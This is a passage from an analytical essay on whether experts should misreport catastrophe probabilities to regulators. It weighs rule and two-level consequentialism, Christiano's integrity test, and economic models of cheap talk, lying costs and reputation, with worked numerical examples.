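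The rule could also do harm where other people ignore it. Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, describes the "ideal world objection" that a rule that would be excellent if everyone followed it can be a very poor guide when some people do not. Suppose most experts double their numbers, and regulators halve whatever they hear. An honest report of 25% then leaves the regulator believing 12.5%, and the measure fails even though the regulator would have wanted it at 25%. Hooker's formulation allows for a minority who reject the code, but not for a profession in which exaggeration is normal. Saying 50% would give the regulator an accurate belief but keep the bad practice going. The expert might do better to say 25% and show how they arrived at it, which gives the regulator a reason not to halve it.

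### Publicity and blame

Hooker's argument against secret exceptions relies on the *publicity condition*, the requirement that a moral principle still work when everyone knows people are following it. In *Publicity in morality*, his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, he connects this condition with how people use moral rules to teach children, judge one another's behaviour and justify their own. He also points out that act consequentialism can imply both that an act is right and that others would be right to punish it.

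*Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (Hooker, 2016) builds on this point about blame. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the public should sometimes react with hostility when a justified secret breach of a good rule comes to light, since otherwise people would conclude that the rule no longer held. They also doubt that blaming someone who followed the best procedure for making decisions would do any good.

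Two experts might both have a credence of 10%. One says 20% and saves lives, which is right, but the public should condemn that expert if the truth comes out. The other says 10%, which is wrong, but nobody should blame them. Hooker thinks this conflicts badly with the ordinary belief that wrong acts are normally the ones that deserve blame. If public rules determine who deserves blame, he argues, there is good reason to think they also determine which acts are wrong. An act consequentialist can reply that blame is only a way of influencing behaviour and need not correspond to wrongness. Hooker grants that this is consistent, but it gives "wrong" a meaning that few people would recognise.

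De Lazari-Radek and Singer also use Margaret Little's case of a world with one genius and a million people who can follow only very simple rules. The best shared code would have to suit the million, and it seems implausible that the genius must obey it. Hooker concedes that a single code for everyone is less convincing in such a world, but says that rule utilitarians have been asking what morality requires of people who are roughly similar in intelligence. A volcanologist can know far more than a regulator about magma without being a better judge of when to deceive one, so this expertise alone would not put the volcanologist in the genius's position.

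Other philosophers reject the publicity condition altogether. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that nearly every moral theory fails it, including Kant's. If a theory requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice, and the only way to prevent one is to make everybody stop believing the theory, then anyone who follows the theory must make that happen. To escape this result, a theory would have to rank its own acceptance above every other value, which Eggleston considers unreasonable. He admits that such situations are unlikely to arise, but his argument requires only that they be possible.

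If Eggleston is right, we should not reject a moral theory merely because it would require secrecy in some bizarre situation. But we can still ask whether a proposed rule would work if people knew about it. A general permission to inflate the reported probability whenever a disaster is at stake fails that test in ordinary circumstances.

### Cholbi's argument about burdens

Cholbi tries to find an objection to esoteric morality that a consequentialist would have to take seriously. Saying that deception is wrong would not persuade consequentialists, because they think it is sometimes right. He also thinks it is not enough to appeal to a duty not to hide evidence from others, since moral reasons might outweigh that duty.

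Cholbi himself objects that nobody can justify a distribution of burdens without consulting the people who bear them. Acting on a moral theory benefits some people and burdens others, and those who are burdened have evidence that nobody else has about how heavy the burden is. Someone who has never lost a home, for example, cannot fully judge what losing one is like. Their testimony is fallible, as Scrooge's complaints about ordinary moral demands show, but inquiry has to begin with it. Cholbi adds that the parts of a moral theory depend on one another, so people who find its burdens unacceptable may have good grounds for revising any other part of it. He concludes that the whole theory must be open to their scrutiny.

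Suppose much of the harm done by the safety measure in the running example falls on families who have to leave their homes. These families know things about that harm that the expert does not. If they hear that the risk is 20%, they cannot say whether they would move to cut the risk from 10% to 7%, which is the choice the expert thinks they face.

This is a good reason to tell them the real number, but it does not quite show that the lie is wrong, because the expert could ask the families about that trade hypothetically and still deceive the regulator. Cholbi objects to a moral theory that some people must not know about, but an expert who openly defended act consequentialism and lied only about a probability would not be hiding their moral theory.

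Cholbi also allows people to set their principles aside in an emergency, if they have openly agreed to do so. He compares this to a constitution that lets a chief executive suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. A public could similarly authorise officials to withhold risk estimates during an evacuation. It would gain much less by authorising them to state false estimates, because people who remembered the arrangement would doubt every official number once an evacuation began.

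### Hare's two levels

Hare, unlike Hooker, agreed with act consequentialists about what makes an act right. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagined an "archangel" who knows all the relevant facts, reasons without error and has no favourites. An archangel could use critical thinking to work out the best act in every situation. His opposite extreme was a "prole", who has every human weakness to a high degree and needs simple principles learned from others. Real people fall between the two, so they need critical thinking to choose their principles and intuitive thinking for daily use.

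The 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rule Consequentialism* lists four reasons for not calculating case by case. People often lack information about the consequences. Getting it may take more time or effort than the decision is worth. People also make mistakes, especially when the calculation is complex or they are rushed or biased. And if everyone knew that others would lie whenever a calculation favoured it, trust might break down, although philosophers such as D. H. Hodgson and David Lewis have disagreed about whether it would.

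As evidence of bias, Hooker observes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also benefit the country most. They are presumably sincere, but they cannot all be right. Experts who believe the world would be safer if it took their subject more seriously may be making the same kind of mistake.

Confident people can do great harm by acting on such calculations. Suppose 100 experts each feel sure that a lie would save a net 20,000 lives. If 55 of them are right, and the other 45 have overlooked a harm that turns the gain into a net loss of 30,000 lives, the first group's lies save 1.1 million lives and the second group's lose 1.35 million. A firm rule against lying would have been better for the world, even though most of the experts were right. Feeling sure does not exempt an expert from this argument, because the 45 who were wrong also felt sure.

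Hare would still call the 55 successful lies right, but would criticise the disposition to tell them. We could therefore regret that an honest expert failed to save 20,000 lives and still think the expert had the character we want experts to have.

### The calm, well-informed forecaster

Some people are less biased than others, and some decisions allow plenty of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that act consequentialism strictly implies that each person should use whatever decision procedure is best for that individual, which may vary from person to person. In practice, most act consequentialists recommend the same familiar rules to everyone. A forecaster with an excellent record, months to think and nothing to gain could fairly ask whether those rules apply to her.

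Her record supports lying less than she might hope, because it shows only that she can judge how likely events are. To lie well, she would also have to judge the regulator's threshold, the reason for it and what everyone else who heard the number would do. Nobody has scored her on any of those judgments, so even if she is close to an archangel in forecasting earthquakes, she may be no better than average at predicting how regulators will act.

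If she has plenty of time to check her calculation, she also has time to publish it, answer objections and take the argument to the legislature. The cases in which honest persuasion is too slow are mostly emergencies, when it is hardest to stay calm.

She also cannot check her reasoning the way forecasters improve their estimates, by showing it to people who disagree. Each person she consults about the lie could expose it, and anyone she trusts with the secret probably shares her views already. The decision to lie therefore gets less scrutiny than the forecast did, although it depends on more guesses.

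None of this proves that she should tell the truth. If she has somehow got every judgement right, two-level consequentialism implies that lying would be the right act. Hare wanted dispositions firm enough to make people keep the rules except in rare and extreme circumstances, and a possible catastrophe is among the most extreme. Hooker's exception for disasters raises the same difficulty, but Hare cannot solve it with Kahn's test, because for him the rightness of her lie depends on its own consequences and not on what would happen if everyone in her position lied.

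### Choosing as if everyone would know

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wants to keep weighing consequences case by case without becoming untrustworthy. In his essay *Integrity for consequentialists*, he suggests evaluating each option as if choosing it would make everyone know you are the kind of person who chooses it.

If a friend has told you a secret, for example, and you are thinking of sharing it, you should consider what you would have lost if the friend had known you would share it. The friend would probably not have told you, and losing that confidence is usually worse than forgoing whatever you would gain by sharing the secret. It is odd to count a loss that seems to lie in the past, so Christiano decides as if he did not yet know whether the friend would confide in him.

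If the regulator knew that this expert reports 20% when their real estimate is 10%, the false number would not trigger the measure, so the calculation would no longer include the 20,000 lives. The regulator might never have consulted the expert.

The test also covers conduct that a literal rule against lying would miss. Christiano complains that someone bound only by the literal content of their word is barely more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples. An official who mentions two near misses and leaves out fifty safe years has not lied, but would not want listeners to know how they choose their facts.

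### When detection is unlikely

Christiano suggests making decisions as if other people magically learned about our choices. To justify this pretence, he lists what actually shapes their expectations of us: their past experience with us and with similar people, our reputation, their reasoning about what we would do, and their attempts to read our character. Together these must account for all of their expectations. He thinks each gives us some reason to act with integrity, so replacing them all with the pretence leads to nearly the same decisions.

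Christiano argues that a lie with a 5% chance of discovery should worry us about as much as one with a 50% chance, because people react about ten times as strongly when they discover the lie they were less likely to catch. Deterring lies requires heavier punishment when few of them are discovered. People also see fewer examples of misconduct that is hard to detect, so each one has more influence on what they believe. And they tend to see cheating that would probably have gone unnoticed as better evidence of a person's real character.

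Suppose a lie would save 20,000 lives but has a 50% chance of being exposed, and exposure would lead to 50,000 deaths through lost trust. The expected deaths from exposure are 25,000, more than the lie would save. If the chance of exposure falls to 5% and nothing else changes, the expected deaths fall to 2,500 and the lie looks well worth telling. But if exposure would now lead to ten times as many deaths, or 500,000, the expected deaths are 25,000 again.

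Christiano offers reasons for the tenfold figure but no measurements, and he accepts that the drawbacks of punishing people may weaken the effect. The damage from exposure is also limited. A regulator who already ignores an expert cannot ignore them any further, so the loss cannot keep growing as detection becomes less likely. At a 0.05% chance of discovery, exposure would have to cause 50 million deaths to keep the expected number of deaths at 25,000. The claim is most believable when one exposed lie would discredit a whole profession, because then there is much more trust to lose.

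### Christiano's decision theory and the lies he would tell

Some of Christiano's reasons depend on an unusual theory of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, you consider only what your choice would bring about. Christiano instead uses *updateless decision theory*, under which, roughly, you follow the policy you would have wanted to adopt before learning your situation. He can therefore consider that similar people facing similar choices will tend to decide as he does, and that others may predict his decision by working through his reasoning in advance, although his choice causes neither.

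On Christiano's view, the regulator's trust in an expert depends partly on a prediction of what such experts do, and the expert's decision whether to lie settles whether that prediction was correct. Causal decision theorists will find this mysterious, because a secret lie today cannot change what the regulator believed about experts yesterday. They can accept his points about reputation and about causing people to distrust similar experts, but those points don't apply when the lie is certain to stay hidden.

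Christiano says he will probably lie if someone asks him a question he does not want to answer and declining would reveal the answer. He also does not treat promises as unbreakable. He argues that this is consistent with his test because he has said so in public and people can take it into account.

Sidgwick's voter, who gives a false answer about a secret ballot, passes the test for the same reason. A lie can still conceal something when people expect it, but it usually can't persuade them. If everyone knew that officials answered "2%" whenever a refusal would cause alarm, the answer would still hide the real estimate, but it would no longer calm anyone. Christiano's exception might therefore excuse an official who wanted only to keep an estimate confidential, but it does not excuse an expert who says 20% in order to be believed.

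### A lie that nobody could discover

Suppose the expert in the running example is dying, has told nobody their real credence and has left no notes. The measure will still save a net 20,000 lives on average, and honest argument has failed. The replies then give different answers:

| Reply | Does it rule out the lie? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker, with no exception for disasters | Yes | The best code forbids lying, whoever finds out. |
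| Hooker, with the exception taken literally | No | The lie might prevent a million deaths. |
| Hooker, with Kahn's test | Yes, unless experts could keep to a narrow exception | A general permission would destroy the warnings it was meant to help. |
| Cholbi | Not by itself | His argument is against secret moral theories. |
| Hare | No, but a well-trained expert would not tell it | The act has the best consequences, and the disposition does not. |
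| Christiano, with updateless decision theory | Yes | The regulator's trust still depends on what experts like this one do. |
| Christiano, with causal decision theory | No | A dying expert has no reputation left to protect, and nobody will hear of the lie. |

Christiano discusses an even more extreme case, in which the other person has never met anyone like you and cannot predict you. He seems to accept that integrity might serve no purpose there, but he thinks behaviour should change quickly with any step away from that extreme. The dying expert's case is already less extreme, because regulators have dealt with many other experts.

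An act consequentialist who accepts everything Hare says about bias and hurry could therefore still tell this lie. To reject the lie, they would have to agree with Hooker that an act can be wrong even if it has the best consequences, or with Christiano that a choice can matter for reasons other than what it causes.

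## Formal models of what an audience believes when the speaker has a motive

Even the dying expert's lie works only if the regulator believes it, and a regulator who knows the expert's motive has little reason to believe it. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson described an early version of this problem in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), and economists have since built mathematical models of it.

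### Hodgson and Lewis on utilitarians who know one another

Hodgson argued that in a society where everyone is a perfectly rational act-utilitarian and everyone knows it, people would have no reason to believe one another. Piper explains why in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*. Telling the truth does good only if the hearer expects the truth, since otherwise the hearer will not act on it. So the speaker will tell the truth only if the hearer expects it, and the hearer, knowing this, will expect it only if the speaker is going to tell it. Because each one's decision depends on the other's, the speaker has no more reason to say that the chance of catastrophe is 10% than to say anything else, even though nobody in this society wants to deceive anyone.

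David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these utilitarians know only what the example stipulates. Real people also know, for instance, that English speakers have nearly always used "10%" to mean 10%. This precedent gives hearers a reason to expect the truth, and that expectation gives speakers a reason to tell it.

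Piper objects that this begs the question, because a society of pure act-utilitarians could never have established the precedent. That may be true of a society that was utilitarian from the start, but an actual utilitarian learns to speak among people who mostly tell the truth for non-utilitarian reasons.

Hodgson's book also contains a variant, described in Sumner's (1969) review *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, that is closer to the case of an expert advising a regulator. In it, Smith is the only act-utilitarian in his society, and everybody else knows he is one and understands what follows from it. Hodgson argues that Smith will sometimes fail to produce the best consequences, because what others know about him prevents some of the good he could otherwise do. J. L. Mackie replied in 1973 that a lone act-utilitarian need not defeat his own efforts in this way.

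Smith's utilitarianism is a reason to believe him if he and his listeners want the same decisions, but a reason to doubt him if they count only a sixth of the deaths. Lewis's precedent doesn't help much here, because everyone can agree on what "20%" means and still doubt that Smith believes it.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if nobody can verify it and sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off. The standard model is from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, the receiver chooses an action that affects them both, and they disagree somewhat about which action is best. Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver can learn from the message only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

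Suppose the probability of a disaster is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A regulator wants to set a safety budget that matches the probability, but the expert who reports it always wants the budget that would suit a probability 10 points higher. If the regulator took reports at face value, an expert who believed the probability was 10% would say 20%. A regulator who expected this would subtract 10 points, so the expert would say 30%. Each correction would lead to further exaggeration, so an exact number cannot be credible.

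The regulator can believe a vaguer statement. Suppose the expert says only "below 30%" or "above 30%", and the regulator budgets for the middle of that range, which is 15% or 65%. An expert whose credence is exactly 30% wants a budget for 40%, halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the statements. Anyone with a lower credence prefers the budget for 15%, and anyone with a higher one prefers the budget for 65%. No expert would gain by making the other statement, so the regulator can believe whichever one it hears.

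As the disagreement grows, the expert can credibly convey less. If the expert wanted a budget 20 points higher, the dividing line would have to be 10%, and at 25 points or more no statement would be credible. There is also always an outcome, which economists call *babbling*, in which the regulator ignores everything the expert says and the expert, knowing this, might as well talk at random.

### Warning many countries at once

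Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, apply this reasoning to an expert who warns the world about a shared danger, with climate change as their main case. The expert, a utilitarian, knows how severe the damage from emissions will be, while *n* identical countries know only the range of possibilities. The expert makes a public statement, and each country then chooses its own emissions.

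In their worked example, a country that emits *e* gains *e* − *e*²/2 from its own production and loses *k*/2 times the square of the world's total emissions, where *k* measures how damaging emissions are. If the country emits slightly more, it gains 1 − *e* per extra unit and suffers *k* times the world total in extra damage. With *n* countries all emitting *e*, that total is *ne*. Each country therefore stops where 1 − *e* = *nke*, which gives

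*e* = 1/(1 + *nk*).

The expert counts the damage to all *n* countries, so for the expert the extra damage is *n* times as large. The expert would like each country to stop where 1 − *e* = *n*²*ke*, which gives

*e* = 1/(1 + *n*²*k*).

The two formulas match if the countries believe that the damage is *n* times its true value. For example, with ten countries and a true *k* of 0.01, countries that know the truth each emit 0.91, while the expert wants each to emit 0.5. They would choose 0.5 if they believed that *k* was 0.1.

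Suppose everyone knows that *k* lies between 0.01 and 0.08. Even if the truth is 0.01, the expert wants the countries to believe 0.1, which is above the worst case of 0.08. The expert would therefore claim 0.08 whatever the truth was, and the countries, knowing this, would ignore the claim. Colo and Pommey prove that communication always fails completely if *n* is at least as large as the worst possible damage divided by the mildest.

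Under two mild technical assumptions, it fails earlier, once *n* times the mildest damage reaches the average that countries expected beforehand. For a warning to be credible, there must be some level of damage at which the expert is equally happy to give it or withhold it. At that level, the warning has to make countries more pessimistic than the expert wants. But if the expert warns about nearly everything, countries that hear a warning expect little more than the average damage. If the expert warns only about worse damage, a warning makes countries expect more damage, but the expert also wants them to expect more.

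Colo and Pommey list three causes of failure: many contributors, low marginal harm to each contributor, and limited uncertainty about the damage. In their formulas for identical countries, doubling the harm in every possible case changes nothing, because the result depends on the ratio of the worst or average harm to the mildest. The second and third causes are therefore largely about the same ratio.

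The regulator in the running example counts a sixth of the deaths, as one of six identical countries would. The credences for the earlier group of hazards ranged from 5% to 25%, so the largest was only five times the smallest. If the regulator were choosing how much to spend, a speaker known to be an act consequentialist could therefore convey no information to it.

Climate change has far more uncertainty but also far more contributors. Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022), in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, cite a survey in which estimates of the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide run from about $13 to $2,387. If these were the mildest and worst cases, the ratio would be 179, and the 193 members of the United Nations would be enough to make communication fail if they were all alike. But countries differ, and for unequal countries Colo and Pommey replace the number of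 countries with the total damage divided by the damage to the worst-hit country. If the worst-hit country suffered a tenth of the total, that figure would be 10, and their result would no longer guarantee failure.

### Why the honest expert is ignored too

In this model, the countries ignore the expert because of what the expert wants, whether or not the expert lies. Colo and Pommey believe that climate scientists tell the truth but "speak into the wind" because their audience expects exaggeration. Once the audience understands the motive, the expert gains nothing by reporting either a false number or the true one, which undermines the argument for misreporting but also weakens the argument for honesty.

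An expert can be credible only if the expert would sometimes want to reassure people. In the example with ten countries and a mildest case of 0.01, suppose the countries initially expect damage of more than 1, a hundred times the mildest case. They would cut their emissions so drastically that an expert who knew the damage was mild would want them to know the truth. Colo and Pommey prove that some credible communication is then possible. People who warn of a catastrophe may therefore be more credible if they say what would make them lower their estimate, provided they really would lower it.

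An expert who cared only about the professional duty to be accurate would have no reason to exaggerate. But Colo and Pommey show that the countries cannot take exact reports at face value if the expert gives any weight to their welfare. This gives an act consequentialist a practical reason to want the disposition that Hooker and Hare recommend. A regulator who knows that an expert will report their credence regardless of the results can act on an honest report of 25%, which saves a net 65,000 lives in the running example. But it is hard to show the regulator that one has this disposition, because an expert who lacked it would also claim to have it.

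In a version of the model with two groups of countries, communication is easiest for an expert who cares only about the group most exposed to the damage and hardest for one who cares only about the least exposed group. Colo and Pommey also suggest addressing a few political decision-makers instead of the public, or grouping countries into climate clubs, because both reduce *n*.

Credible information is not always useful. In one numerical example, an expert can inform two countries and improve the outcome. Four countries would not believe the expert, although the information would still help them. With six, the information would not help even if they believed it. In another example, four countries believe the expert, and the outcome is worse than if they had learned nothing. Countries that learn the damage is mild emit more, and the harm this does to the others can outweigh the gain from deeper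 cuts when the damage is severe. An expert who cares about consequences would then have a reason to keep quiet, and could do so without lying.

The model describes a single conversation, with one expert voice and no evidence that the audience can check. Colo and Pommey think this setup fits climate science around 1990 better than climate science today, and acknowledge that scientific reputation may restore some credibility.

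### Exaggeration that works afterwards but not beforehand

Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements*, reach a result more favourable to exaggeration. In their model, news media know more than countries do about climate damage, and countries decide whether to join a treaty. Too few join, because each can benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Exaggeration brings more countries into the treaty and raises global welfare when judged *ex post*, after the facts about the damage are fixed, but its effects on both are ambiguous *ex ante*, before anyone knows how severe the damage is.

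The running example shows how the two judgements can differ. Suppose half of all hazards have a 10% chance of disaster, the other half have a higher chance, and experts describe them all in the same alarming terms. The regulator knows experts do this, so it acts as if every hazard had the average chance of disaster.

| Credence for the worse half | Average credence behind a warning | What the regulator does | Change in net lives saved per hazard, compared with honesty |
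|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 21% | Always adopts the measure | +10,000 |
| 24% | 17% | Never adopts the measure | −31,000 |

In the first row, the serious hazards make warnings about the milder ones more credible. The regulator knows about the practice, but it cannot tell the hazards apart and prefers acting on all of them to acting on none. In the second row, the milder hazards bring the probability implied by a warning below the 20% threshold, so nobody acts on the serious ones. An expert who looked only at a 10% hazard in the first row would count 20,000 lives saved and might recommend the practice without checking whether the other hazards were at 32% or 24%.

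This also qualifies Colo and Pommey's result. An audience can know that a speaker exaggerates and still do roughly what the speaker wants, if the true risks are often high enough.

### Evidence that others can check

Vosooghi and Caparrós model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, as an adviser that can withhold information but cannot invent it. They assume that the IPCC wants the best outcome for the world, and that outsiders would detect any finding it fabricated, causing it a severe loss of prestige. It can still decide whether to draw attention to a published result.

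The panel cannot gain by keeping quiet if it knows the social cost of emissions exactly. If it hid all the milder findings, countries would take silence as a sign of mild news and assume the cost was the average of what it might be hiding. The panel would then want to reveal any hidden finding worse than that average. This would lower the average of the findings still hidden, so the panel would want to reveal the worst of those too, and so on until it had nothing left to hide. Economists call this *unravelling*.

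When the panel may not know the answer, countries cannot tell whether its silence is concealment or ignorance. Vosooghi and Caparrós find that the panel then reveals all values above a threshold, even where doing so moves the world further from the best outcome, and stays silent about lower ones. The range in which it stays silent shrinks to nothing as its information improves. The result holds whether countries respond to a defector by abandoning cooperation altogether or by continuing without it.

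A claim differs from cheap talk when the audience can check it. A volcanologist can show a regulator gas readings and the dates of past eruptions, and the regulator can ask another volcanologist whether this evidence supports a probability of 10%. A forecast about a technology that has never existed rests more on judgement, so the regulator has less to check. The expert can still publish the steps of the argument, and each step that others can test makes the final number less like cheap talk.

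### Inflated language

Most lies are possible but carry some penalty for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who can say anything but incurs a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. The penalty may come from the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying.

In the outcomes Kartik focuses on, nearly every sender exaggerates, and receivers adjust for it. Senders accept the burden of lying because the truth would now mislead, just as an honest estimate of 25% would be read as 12.5% if experts usually doubled their numbers. A sender who exaggerates is then only using words as receivers understand them. Yet everyone would be better off if all senders could stop together, because they would communicate the same beliefs without the burden of lying.

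Exaggeration also destroys information at the top of the scale. Suppose every speaker reports double their credence, up to the maximum of 100%. Listeners can recover 10% from "20%" and 40% from "80%", but every speaker whose credence is 50% or higher gives the same report, "100%". Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind occurs however strong the disincentive to lie, although it becomes slight when the disincentive is strong. This matters for warnings of catastrophe because the listener can no longer distinguish a serious danger from a near certainty.

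Laboratory evidence gives this account some support. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let participants send free messages, spend money to make a message more convincing, or do both. Participants preferred free messages. When the two sides' interests diverged further, communication through free messages tended to break down, and senders with high values to report began spending money to back them up. Kartik's model fitted the data best among those the study considered. People who are somewhat averse to lying convey more information than a pure cheap-talk model predicts, so the complete failure of communication in Colo and Pommey's model is probably too pessimistic for real people.

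### Building credibility and spending it

An expert who advises the same regulator for years has a reputation to lose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who does not know a speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's conduct. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even a speaker whose interests conflict with the listener's can benefit from doing this, because they can exploit the listener's trust later. Sobel also describes when it is advantageous to "cash in" on a reputation.

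Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern in this line of research, in which a speaker builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it. The incentive to exploit trust is strongest when a single decision matters more than everything the speaker might influence afterwards, and a decision about a possible catastrophe can easily look like that. A regulator who has received accurate advice about small hazards from an expert for twenty years therefore has less reason than it might seem to trust that expert about an enormous one.

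A listener could threaten to ignore anyone who lies once. If the truth eventually comes out, this threat can in theory keep a speaker honest. But *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) points to a weakness when the speaker is the only expert available, because the punishment also hurts the listener. In the running example, a regulator that ignores an honest report of 25% loses the equivalent of 2,500 lives by its own count. Both sides would do better to forgive and start again, and a speaker who expects forgiveness has less reason to fear being caught in a lie. The paper proves that when the two sides can renegotiate in this way, the listener always does worse than the best result that unforgiving punishment could achieve.

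Reputation works best when listeners can see whether a speaker kept their word. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives the example of the bank First Boston, which paid lower bonuses than it had promised in the early 1990s and lost many key staff to its rival Merrill Lynch. In the paper's model, a person announces what they will do, and future audiences learn whether they did it. Under certain conditions, a patient person can always earn a good return from a reputation for honesty. Audiences can't check a forecast of extinction this way, but an expert can still make promises about their own conduct that people can check, such as publishing the data by June or revising the estimate if a test fails.

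### When protecting credibility means understating

The fear of losing credibility can encourage lying as well as honesty. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes an adviser who has exactly the same goals as the decision-maker, but whom the decision-maker suspects of bias. His example is a social scientist who is not racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, the policymaker may think she is racist and discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend the policy so that her later advice can still do good.

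In Morris's model, an adviser receives a usually correct signal about which of two possibilities is true, and a biased adviser always wants the decision-maker to believe the higher one. Suppose each possibility starts at 50% and the signal is right 80% of the time. If the decision-maker is sure the adviser is honest, hearing "high" raises the probability they assign to the higher possibility to 80%. If they think there is an even chance that the adviser is biased and would say "high" regardless of the signal, it rises only to 60%. Honest advisers therefore benefit from being trusted, as biased ones do.

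A biased adviser says "high" more often than an honest one, so saying "high" lowers an adviser's reputation and saying "low" raises it. Morris shows that this is true whatever actually happens, although a correct warning lowers the adviser's reputation less than an incorrect one. An honest adviser who cares enough about being heard in future will sometimes say "low" after seeing evidence for "high". If she cares even more, nobody learns anything from what she says.

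An expert who believes 25% might likewise say 15% to avoid sounding like an alarmist. In the running example, the regulator then doesn't adopt the measure and 65,000 more people die on average, but the expert may keep more influence over later decisions. Anyone who argues against overstating because it risks future credibility must accept that the same reasoning can support understating. Concern for reputation can distort an expert's report in this way, but it also restrains biased advisers and helps decision-makers identify them. Any of these three effects can be the largest, so Morris does not conclude that reputations are harmful on balance.

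### What a lie costs in later warnings

The expert's original lie, saying 20% when their credence is 10%, saves a net 20,000 lives on average. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone exposes the lie, and that the regulator would then ignore one later warning. If heeding that warning would save *W* lives, the risk of exposure loses 0.25*W* lives on average. The lie then saves more lives than it loses only if *W* is below 80,000.

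An honest warning at 25% is worth 65,000 lives. If exposure of the lie would waste one such warning, the expected loss is 16,250 lives, and the lie still does slightly more good than harm. The expected loss rises to 32,500 lives if exposure would waste two, and the lie then does more harm than good.

A fixed 25% does not account for the effect of time. An expert who lies has to keep the lie secret until the later warning. If the chance of exposure is 5% each year, the chance that the lie stays secret for ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

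| Years until the later warning | Chance of exposure by then | The lie pays only if that warning is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 400,000 lives |
| 5 | 23% | 88,000 lives |
| 10 | 40% | 50,000 lives |
| 20 | 64% | 31,000 lives |
| 40 | 87% | 23,000 lives |

If the later warning is worth 65,000 lives, the lie is no longer worthwhile when the wait exceeds about seven years. A young expert therefore has much more to lose than one about to retire, and an institution that expects to give advice for a century has more to lose than either.

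An expert who lies once will probably meet other cases where a lie would help. Suppose each lie carries a separate 25% chance of exposure, and the first exposure permanently ends the expert's influence. An expert who lies at every opportunity will on average tell four lies, including the exposed one, and save 80,000 lives. Losing two warnings about hazards at 25% would mean 130,000 more deaths. In this example, an expert who uses up credibility on every hazard at 10% has too little left for the hazards at 25%, where the gains are larger.

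Credibility is useless after human extinction, but accounting for this changes the calculation very little. If the measure reduces the risk to 7%, there is still a 93% chance that people will be around to need the later warning, so the limit with a 25% chance of exposure rises only from 80,000 lives to 86,000. The adjustment would make much difference only if the speaker thought extinction was much closer to certain, or was convinced that no later warning could matter.

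These calculations assume the 25% and 5% figures, and that exposure makes the regulator ignore the expert completely. Experiments and field studies are needed to measure how much trust people withdraw after a false alarm, and people may react more strongly to a lie than to an honest mistake. If, as Christiano suggests, people punish well-hidden lies more heavily, a low chance of exposure is less reassuring than the table implies.

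### How people can expose a forecast that nobody can score

To expose a misreported probability, someone needs evidence of what the expert believed, but doesn't need to know the true probability. The expert might have written "about 10%" in an email or said it to a colleague who later changes jobs. If the expert has published a model, someone else can run it and get 10%.

Telling different audiences different things is also risky. The second agency in the running example, which is deciding whether to build shelters, makes a better decision if it hears 10%. An expert who tells the regulator 20% and the agency 10% avoids distorting the shelter decision, but the two offices may compare the figures and discover the discrepancy. Telling both of them 20% makes discovery less likely but does more harm, because the agency then makes a worse decision about the shelters.

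A speaker's conduct can also reveal what they believe. Bils and colleagues model a spy who delays using secret information because using it would reveal that the spy has it. Similarly, an expert who publicly gives a high chance of disaster but invests, insures and buys property as though the chance were low can reveal a lower private estimate. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because people often fail to act on dangers they sincerely believe in.

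Shorter-range forecasts on related subjects may also reveal a habit of overestimating risk. If an expert gives each of 100 independent smaller hazards a 20% chance, and 20% is right, the chance that ten or fewer occur is about 0.6%. If only ten did occur, that would show that the expert's numbers were too high, but not that the expert knew it.

Finally, critics may infer dishonesty from a motive alone. After Hong and Zhao's paper appeared online, *Townhall* magazine ran an article headed "Academics 'Prove' It's Okay To Lie About Climate Change", and other outlets followed. They relied on a published account of why someone might exaggerate; nobody had checked a forecast or caught a scientist misreporting one. In *Media bias and the climate issue*, Hong and Zhao reply that explaining why some media exaggerate does not justify lying, and that their critics used the paper to attack climate science,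 which it was not about.

Honest experts can therefore lose credibility too, which makes lying look less risky by comparison. If an honest expert has a 10% chance of being wrongly discredited and a lying expert has a 25% chance of being discredited, the lie adds only 15 percentage points of risk, and the limit on the later warning rises from 80,000 lives to about 133,000. The honest expert still has one advantage, because anyone who investigates their emails, models and private advice will keep finding the same number.

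## Many advocates deciding separately: the unilateralist's curse

Most of the calculations so far have involved a single expert. But if twenty people know enough about a hazard to advise the regulator, any of them could say 20% instead of 10%. They will disagree about how much good the lie would do, and whoever tells it has probably overestimated the good.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general problem of this kind, the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of many well-meaning people can take a harmful step alone, the step gets taken too often. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin, who thought a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised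 that uranium might make a bomb possible, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

### The formula

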